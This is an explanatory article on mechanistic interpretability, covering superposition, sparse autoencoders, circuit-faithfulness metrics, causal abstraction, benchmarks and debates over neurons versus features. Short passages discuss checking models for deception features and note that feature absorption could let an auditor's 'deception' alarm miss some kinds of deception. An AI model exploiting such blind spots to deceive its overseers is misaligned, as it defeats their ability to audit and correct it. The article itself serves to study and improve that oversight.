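# How far mechanistic interpretability can reach by the mid-2030s, and what counts as success short of full transparency

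## What does mechanistic interpretability study, and what would full transparency require?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Those rules are in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guesses. Under the paper's definition, someone understands a network if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Someone can therefore meet the definition by achieving such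 a goal, even if they are far from able to predict the network's behaviour.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces mechanistic interpretability to the 1980s, before it had that name, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. The modern programme grew out of work on image models in the 2010s. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers found a neuron that detected cars and could see how it drew on neurons that detected wheels in the lower part of the picture. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to language models, where most neurons turned out to make no sense on their own. Since then, researchers have devoted much of their work to finding better units than neurons.

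### From text to activations

Today's leading language models are mostly transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that now counts as small, each list has 1,600 numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to its numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

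Every layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions in the text. An attention head compares the current token with itself and each earlier one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and brings over a blend of those tokens' content in those proportions. The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that works on each position separately. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. If h is the residual stream on entering a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then:

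h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the network converts the final position's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the result.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have written so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much a given block contributed to an output. This sum doesn't show why the block wrote what it did, because that depends nonlinearly on everything before it.

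GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 MLP neurons. Examining each neuron for one minute would take a person more than 5,000 hours. Open models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 now reach a trillion parameters, over 600 times as many as GPT-2 XL.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is one entry in the MLP's longer list. It is a natural candidate for the unit of study because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had the much larger GPT-4 write an explanation of what each neuron responds to, and OpenAI released the results for all 307,200. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect on the model's behaviour. One likely reason is that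 many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. Attention heads have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and whole layers are too coarse to serve as the unit of study.

Researchers have therefore moved to studying features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the network represents internally. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept and that the feature causally affect behaviour involving that concept. Researchers usually look for a direction in activation space, which is a fixed set of proportions across all the entries in the list of activations. They measure how strongly the feature is present by multiplying each activation by its proportion and adding the results. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that such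 directions are the right units of analysis. The survey treats it as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The parts can be attention heads and MLP blocks, or features. Amodei gives the example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate one for Austin.

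### Superposition, with five arrows

A list of 1,600 numbers allows at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than that by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon.

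Five features can be represented by arrows of length 1, drawn from one point 72 degrees apart and labelled A to E in order. Storing several features means adding their arrows, and a feature's reading is how far the total extends along its own arrow. For two arrows at an angle θ, the overlap is cos θ, which is 0.31 for neighbours (72 degrees) and −0.81 for arrows on the far side (144 degrees). So if only A is stored, B and E still read 0.31 each. A threshold removes these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. Only A remains, at 0.69, and a trained network lengthens its arrows to make up the loss.

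Trouble starts when two features are active together.

| Active | A | B | C | D | E | Survives the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | A |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | B |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | A and B |

In the second row, A and C lie on either side of B. Their overlaps with B add up to 0.62, twice the threshold, so B registers falsely. A and C also reduce each other's readings to 0.19, so neither registers. But if each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 2.3 per cent of inputs. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours, which are still read correctly. The network can therefore represent five features in two dimensions with only occasional mistakes.

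The third row suggests a limit of the toy model, whose features mostly occur independently, unlike those in real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar small network on data about which of 10,000 common words occur together in passages of Wikipedia. Under tight compression, or with a penalty on large weights, words that often occur together ended up near one another, and this overlap helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas" from "December". The twelve months formed a circle, a pattern that other researchers had already seen in real language models and that the pentagon picture doesn't explain. Overlap is therefore sometimes part of the signal, and a method that treats all of it as noise will misdescribe the network.

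Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. If it were true, we would expect to find polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that these can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sums of a few overlapping arrows, researchers can try to find those arrows with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They record activations from one place in a model while it processes a large body of text, then train the SAE to rewrite each list of activations h as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary.

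The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry, and sets negative results to zero. Its output, z, is several times longer than h and holds one strength for each dictionary item. The decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds them all up, which gives a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

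The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty meant to limit the number of active items, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty sums the strengths instead of counting active items, because a count jumps from zero to one and is flat everywhere else, which gives ordinary training no slope to follow. However, this sum also shrinks the strengths of items that ought to be active. Training could also reduce the penalty without using fewer items, by making every strength tiny and every dictionary direction long. Designers prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

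The result is an unlabelled dictionary. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate an item most strongly and proposes a name for it. Researchers have extracted millions of items from commercial models this way.

The pentagon shows what can go wrong even with a perfect dictionary. Arrows A and C add up to exactly arrow B at strength 0.62. An SAE that had learned all five directions correctly could therefore describe the same point in two ways, and the wrong one would have the lower loss, because the penalty is 0.62 for B alone and 2 for A and C together. Such exact coincidences should be much rarer in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, the loss measures only how short and accurate a reconstruction is, not whether it uses the directions that the model itself computes with.

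### What probes, ablation and steering each show

Finding a candidate feature leaves open whether the model uses it. Three techniques bear on this, and they license different conclusions.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, for instance whether a sentence is in French. A successful probe shows that the property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model has already computed it at that point. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the example of an image model with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes, just before the layer that detects dog heads. A probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog detector" because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog very well, even though that layer has not yet combined them.

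Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network and checking how the output changes. If the model stops giving the right answer, the answer depended on that part, at least for the inputs tested. If the model still gives the right answer, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the missing one.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs. In its best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such a result shows that changing the activations along one direction is enough to change behaviour, but not that the model represents the concept only in that direction. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests,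 but other structures that also produce refusals may remain unfound.

### Four levels of understanding

When somebody claims to understand part of a model, the claim can sit at any of four levels.

- **Labelling parts.** A label states what a neuron, feature or other component represents or does.
- **Tracing how one output arose.** A trace identifies which parts led to a particular answer on a particular prompt, as with Dallas, Texas and Austin. An attribution graph is a diagram of such a trace. It covers one prompt, and a reworded question may take another route.
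- **Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** Here the test is whether knowledge of the internals lets somebody forecast what the model will do in situations that nobody has tried.
- **Showing that a behaviour is absent.** This is the claim that no input will make the model do a certain thing.

These levels don't strictly build on one another. One can predict a good deal about a model from its past outputs without tracing anything, and a complete set of labels would not by itself yield a trace. The fourth level is different, though. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't verify that it is absent. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and any feasible sample would cover a negligible fraction of them. Olah observes that a statement such as "a model will never lie" concerns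 the worst case, whereas machine learning normally deals with averages.

Full transparency means all four levels for every input. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers the best-developed idea of how researchers might get there. With a complete list of a model's features, they could make statements about all the features at once, including those behind problems nobody had thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues add that checking for the absence of a deception feature would not be enough. A model that knows about the world needs to represent deception, if only to follow a novel. Researchers would have to show that such features take no part in certain circuits, which would require a complete list of connections as well.

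Superposition causes problems here too. When features overlap, so do the connections between them, and some apparent connections are by-products of the packing, like the false reading of B. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series, suggest that analyzing a whole model may be possible only if these "interference weights" can be ignored. They think the weights can probably be ignored, or nearly so, but say they aren't fully convinced. Olah calls the larger plan vague and highly speculative. Amodei has a more modest long-run aim, a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems. A model could pass such a scan and still misbehave on an input that nobody examined.

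## How is an explanation of a model's internals tested?

Researchers test most explanations by overwriting some of a model's activations and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The tests differ in which activations researchers overwrite, what they replace them with and what they count as a match, and an explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

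Suppose researchers believe that a certain circuit carries out a task. To measure its faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the model's behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer that would be right for a slightly altered prompt. If m is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 with every part ablated and 3.3 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 80 per cent.

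A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. If two attention heads do the same job and either would be enough, a circuit with only one of them is fully faithful. But anyone relying on that circuit would expect the behaviour to vanish when the head is ablated, and it wouldn't. Completeness is the degree to which the named parts account for the behaviour. One way to check it is to ablate the circuit and leave everything else running. Barez and colleagues call the share of performance lost this way "necessity" and the share the circuit preserves on its own "sufficiency". Each of the two heads has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. According to the survey, redundant pathways often make it hard to find a circuit that is strictly necessary and sufficient.

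A circuit should also be minimal, with no parts that it doesn't need, because the whole network is perfectly faithful and complete but explains nothing. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve rewards methods that find the parts that help with the task while the circuit is still small. The area between the curve and the 100 per cent line, where smaller is better, also rewards finding the parts that push towards the wrong answer. A circuit without those parts can score above 100 per cent, which means it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

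Even a small, faithful circuit may reveal little about a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across tasks in five language models. Circuits made of large components were similar across examples, but they consisted mostly of the same MLP blocks regardless of the task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

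### What to put in place of a missing part

Researchers can't remove an activation without replacing it with another value. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation uses its average over a set of prompts, and resampled ablation uses its value from another prompt. Zero is an arbitrary choice that can push the network into states it never normally enters, so a bad output may reflect the disruption more than the missing information. Mean and resampled ablation keep the network closer to normal, but they remove only information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt calls for a name, the information that a name should come next survives, so a proposed circuit can omit the parts that supply it without getting a lower score.

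*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how the choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct. Its example is a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The model's designers compiled it from a short program instead of training it, so the right circuit was supposedly known. One connection supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampled ablation swaps each position for an identical one, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on this model and concluded that they failed to find the full circuit. But the reference circuit assumed zero ablation, while the methods used resampling or an approximation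 to it. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". The original study had reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. That figure tended to fall with resampled ablation, and fell again when they ablated at every position in the text. It rose when they ablated connections instead of whole components, and one variant had a median well above 100 per cent. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave a higher result than taking one percentage from the averages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. An average near 100 per cent can therefore hide large errors in both directions, and a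 faithfulness score means little unless researchers also report the ablation method and the prompts.

### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness scores test which parts matter, but not what those parts do. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. Researchers first write down what information each part is supposed to carry, then replace each activation with one from another prompt that should be equivalent if their explanation is right.

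A hypothesis about the model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas might be that one part carries only the state. To test this, researchers can replace that part's activation with one from a prompt about Houston, and the model should still answer Austin. If another part is supposed to be irrelevant, they can replace its activation with one from any prompt. If the whole hypothesis is correct, performance should hold even when they make all the permitted swaps at once. A drop in performance means that the hypothesis left something out, perhaps that the first part also carries the city.

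Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The more information about the prompt each part of the model is assumed to use, the fewer swaps the hypothesis permits and the more easily it passes. If every part is assumed to use every detail, researchers can only swap a prompt with itself, which changes nothing. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompts they sampled.

The full test also takes a lot of computation. It treats every route from input to output separately, so a part can receive different values on different routes. Miller and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of two blocks each. A route can go through or around each of these 96 blocks, so there are 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, routes, even without counting individual heads separately.

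### Loss recovered

Researchers who use SAEs need to know how well the model would work if it had to run on the reconstruction. They splice the reconstruction into the network in place of the real activations and measure the language model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next token. Barez and colleagues give a formula equivalent to this one:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_spliced) / (L_removed − L_original)

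Suppose the loss is 2.00 for the original model, 12.0 with the layer removed and 2.20 with the reconstruction spliced in. Then:

loss recovered = (12.0 − 2.20) / (12.0 − 2.00) = 9.8 / 10 = 98 per cent

The score is this high partly because removing the layer raises the loss so much. If researchers had instead replaced the layer's output with its average, and the loss had risen only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 1.8/2.0, or 90 per cent.

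Training compute offers another way to judge the remaining gap. Loss falls slowly as developers spend more compute on training, and an illustrative curve might be:

L = 1.5 + 0.5 (C/C₀)^(−0.15)

C is the compute spent on training, and C₀ is the amount spent on the original model, so that model's loss is 2.00. Setting L to 2.20 gives (C/C₀)^(−0.15) = 1.4, so C/C₀ = 1.4^(−1/0.15), or about 0.106. The spliced model therefore predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. To match a model trained with 90 per cent of the compute, the reconstruction would have to lower the loss to about 2.008, which means recovering 99.92 per cent. The figures depend on the curve, but wherever loss falls this slowly with compute, a small gap in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

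The average also doesn't show where the errors occur. A reconstruction that was perfect on 98 per cent of tokens and no better than removing the layer on the other 2 per cent would have the same loss, since 0.98 × 2.00 + 0.02 × 12.0 = 2.20. If the rare behaviour an auditor cares about falls within that 2 per cent, the auditor can't tell from a score of 98 per cent that the reconstruction fails there. The score would also be the same if the dictionary were labelled incorrectly or not at all.

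### Scoring a description

Researchers usually test a description of a neuron or feature by checking whether it predicts activations. A language model reads the description and, without seeing the real activations, estimates how active the neuron or feature will be on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real values. OpenAI used this method to score GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure, because if a feature is inactive on 99 per cent of tokens, always guessing "inactive" would be right 99 per cent of the time.

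An explanation's score depends on the text used to test it. If a feature responds only to the word "December" but researchers label it "months", the label will still predict the feature's activations well on passages where December is the only month mentioned. Researchers find these passages when they look for the feature's strongest activations. They would notice the mistake only if they also tested passages that mention other months, such as June.

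Correlation also shows only when a feature is active, not what the model does with it, so a description can score well and yet have little causal connection with behaviour. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, describes a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers would replace the real activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, then check that the model performs as well as before.

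### Causal abstraction

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They write the algorithm down with named intermediate variables and propose where in the network's activations each variable is encoded. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the two outputs.

Mueller and colleagues use the example of adding 17 and 25 by carrying the one. The sum 30 + 47 has nothing to carry, so if researchers copy its carry into 17 + 25, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. They then make the same swap inside the network, copying the activations thought to represent the carry. If the network also gives 32, that is evidence that those activations represent the carry. The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

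A variable rarely has dedicated neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. A few of these coordinates should behave like the carry. Most studies assume that the network stores features as directions and allow only linear maps, in effect rotations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map.

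In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that without that restriction, and under five assumptions, one can map any network that solves a task perfectly onto any algorithm for the task. The proof depends mainly on the assumptions that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. A sufficiently powerful map can then, in effect, identify the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and write in an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, so researchers would credit the network with a computation that the map had done.

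Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They tested whether Pythia, a family of small open language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, could work out which person receives something. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

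The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, simpler maps were enough once a model had been trained for longer, so a map's simplicity is probably some evidence about the network. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. Researchers who use only linear maps avoid the trivial matches but miss anything the network stores in a non-linear form.

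### Several explanations can pass the same test

A related problem, even with simple maps, is that different steps can give the same answers. For example, the logical function XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test them. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with 535.8 different interpretations as logic gates. They also tested two algorithms by causal alignment, and both matched the network perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total. Choosing the simplest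 explanation didn't narrow the options to one. In a wider set of networks, increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

These networks are very different from language models in size and training, but later work has found related problems in language models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search method found structurally different circuits when the input was varied, and that these circuits could substitute for one another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. It found that alternative circuits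 were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, it is still an open question whether circuits made of features have the same problem.

How much this matters depends on how the explanations differ. If two circuits carry out the same algorithm with different parts, someone who wants to know the algorithm loses little by finding only one, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to find both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. The problem is more serious when the algorithms differ, because explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people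 who only need to predict or control behaviour may not need a unique explanation. But they probably do need one to make claims about untested inputs, including the claim that a behaviour is absent, unless all the surviving explanations agree.

### What the benchmarks measure

Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to compare interpretability methods on the same models, prompts and measures. Its four tasks are working out who receives something, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to a Llama model with 8 billion. The Llama model is less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.

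One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. On the Llama model, the best methods' average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.01 or less on the recipient task and arithmetic, 0.09 on colours and 0.18 on the harder science questions. Random circuits scored about 0.74. Current methods clearly find better circuits than random selection does, but they do worse on the more realistic tasks.

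The other half scores methods for locating variables such as the carry. The best results came from a method that uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions, while SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. This half uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it doesn't test explanations of mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition in which entrants made substantial gains at locating variables with non-linear methods. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, some of those gains may come from the power of the map. Running the same methods on untrained networks would help to show how much.

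Other benchmarks cover narrower questions. AxBench measures how well methods steer a model towards a given concept, and SAEBench evaluates only SAEs. Barez and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough and propose five dimensions for judging any method.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
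| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named parts account for? | Loss recovered, or the share of prompts on which the parts have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, setting or paraphrase? | Similarity of the features from repeated runs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without the parts, and kept with only those parts |
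| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

Barez and colleagues also want researchers to compare their results with those from randomly chosen parts of the model of the same size, and to publish failures as well as successes. These practices would address two habits the survey criticises, choosing favourable examples and leaving out simple baselines. The framework doesn't settle what score is good enough. Barez and colleagues concede that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation could be too expensive for large studies.

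The scores on these benchmarks also depend on how strict the tests are. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so they have to use weaker ones. He finds this encouraging because, even without a precise definition of full understanding, the field still has plenty of measures to improve on. He points out that AI capabilities have advanced very quickly even though general intelligence is also hard to define. His team has already made one test slightly stricter. In small models it trained to have few connections, the team's circuits still work when it replaces everything outside them with averages over all the training text, rather than over prompts for one task.

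Gao acknowledges an incentive problem, since few researchers want to publish a result that passes a harder test but looks no more impressive than earlier work. Researchers also can't use a metric on which every method scores zero to tell which of two methods is closer to succeeding, so for now they have to rely on weaker metrics. Progress on those is encouraging only if a method can't score well for the wrong reasons, as the non-linear maps did on networks with random weights.

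## How much of a large model can be labelled today?

The share of a large model that researchers have labelled depends on which parts they count. For several years they mostly counted the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In October 2026 a much-discussed essay argued that they should go back to neurons.

### Thirty million features, out of how many?

The best-known dictionaries date from 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the activations at one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million items. OpenAI trained one with 16 million items on GPT-4 in the same year. Amodei later said that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. If he is right, Anthropic's largest dictionary held about 3 per cent of Sonnet's concepts, and perhaps less, since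 Sonnet wasn't small.

The number of items also overstates how many features the researchers found. About 65 per cent of the 34 million never became active when the team ran 10 million tokens through the model, which leaves around 12 million. Some of the inactive items may represent very rare things, but most were probably useless by-products of training. The dictionary also lacked features for some things the model could name. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, for instance, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

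Nobody has checked Amodei's estimate of a billion, and there may be no true number to find. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions the assumption behind such counts, that a model's computation consists entirely of separate features that each stand for one thing. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, but any computation not made up of such features would be missing from even the longest catalogue.

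### What went wrong with the dictionaries

Every dictionary leaves a residue, the part of the activations that its items can't reconstruct. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with its SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Nobody knows how much of the residue is noise and how much is features too rare for the SAE to learn. Olah has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

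A larger dictionary leaves less of the model's activity unexplained, but it also changes the features. A single feature that responds to mathematical text in a small dictionary may become separate features for algebra, geometry and proofs in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. The number of features found therefore depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose.

Feature absorption does more harm to anyone who relies on the labels. Suppose a model represents the word "short" by adding two arrows of length 1 at right angles, one for the word itself and one for "starts with S". A dictionary with an item for each would use both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. It could instead learn a single item along the diagonal, which rebuilds the same activation at strength √2. This lowers the penalty to about 1.41 with no loss of accuracy, so training favours it.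 The "starts with S" item then does not activate on "short", although it works on many other words, and its label does not mention the exception. An auditor who used a "deception" item as an alarm could miss particular kinds of deception in the same way.

Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 items on the same part of Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting values. The dictionaries shared about 30 per cent of their features. The other 70 per cent may still be real, since each run can find a different subset of the model's features, but no single run gives a complete list. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the main failure modes of SAEs, along with splitting, absorption, and dead and duplicate items. The usual summary scores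 often don't show whether an SAE has picked up something the model learned or a pattern that would also appear in a network with random weights.

### Concepts that lie on curves

An SAE describes everything in terms of straight directions, but models represent some concepts as curves or surfaces. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, collects examples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a loop, and the months in another. They place the years of history along a smooth curve, and do the same with the position of a character in a line of text. Image models lay colours out on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. Goodfire calls the evidence for such curved structure "abundant and undeniable". The evidence is at least varied, coming from several research groups and from models of text, images and genomes.

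Suppose a model represents the time of day as a circle. Three dictionary items, pointing at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., are enough to rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. But each item would be active for 16 hours out of 24, and nobody reading the passages that activate it most strongly would guess that it was one of three items representing the time of day. The penalty favours using more items, because it rises with their total strength. At 4 a.m. the midnight and 8 a.m. items each have strength 1, for a total of 2, while a single item pointing at 4 a.m. would need a strength of only 1. If the dictionary is large enough, the SAE will therefore divide the circle into slices, with one item for each. Keeping the error below 10 per cent takes 32 slices, and keeping it below 1 per cent takes 315. One concept can thus appear in the dictionary as three items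 or as several hundred.

Olah acknowledged in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024 that research on multidimensional features had shown that his team's writing about directions was unclear. Newer methods look for the curves or subspaces directly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes how one such method finds a small subspace for rabbits in an image model, with the ears in one part of it and the face in another.

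These methods also need labels, and most of the labels in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) describe what makes a concept active, not what the model does with it. The paper searched every layer of several Llama and Qwen models for non-linear concepts, then checked whether the input text or the model's predicted next token best explained each one. The input alone best explained 93.4 per cent of the annotated concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.3 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The rest needed evidence from both the input text and the predicted token, and these were more common in later layers.

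### The cat, the car and the letter V

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, doubts that the field needed to replace neurons. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made a neuron responding to both cats and cars a textbook case of unrelated concepts sharing a unit, and in 2023 he started OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, he writes that he and others misread the evidence.

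The neuron, 4e:55, belongs to InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, such as a cat's face narrowing to a point or the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a Dobermann's.

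These extra cases are the best evidence for the new label, since we would expect a V detector, but not a detector of cats and cars, to respond to a pool table. However, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common. A useful further test would compare the neuron's responses to a cat's face and to a plain V of the same size and angle. If the cat produces a much stronger response, the neuron is also detecting something else about cats, and the new label is incomplete.

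Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each detecting one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. Other findings from the same model fit his view less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to its early layers, split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features, and found curve detectors that weren't visible in any single neuron. So at least some of the model's features seem to be spread over several neurons. Cammarata's account allows for this, because he accepts that older networks sometimes learned badly.

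### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most neurons with several meanings to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing extends to a related thing, then to something related to that. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed two unrelated things, as it would under superposition.

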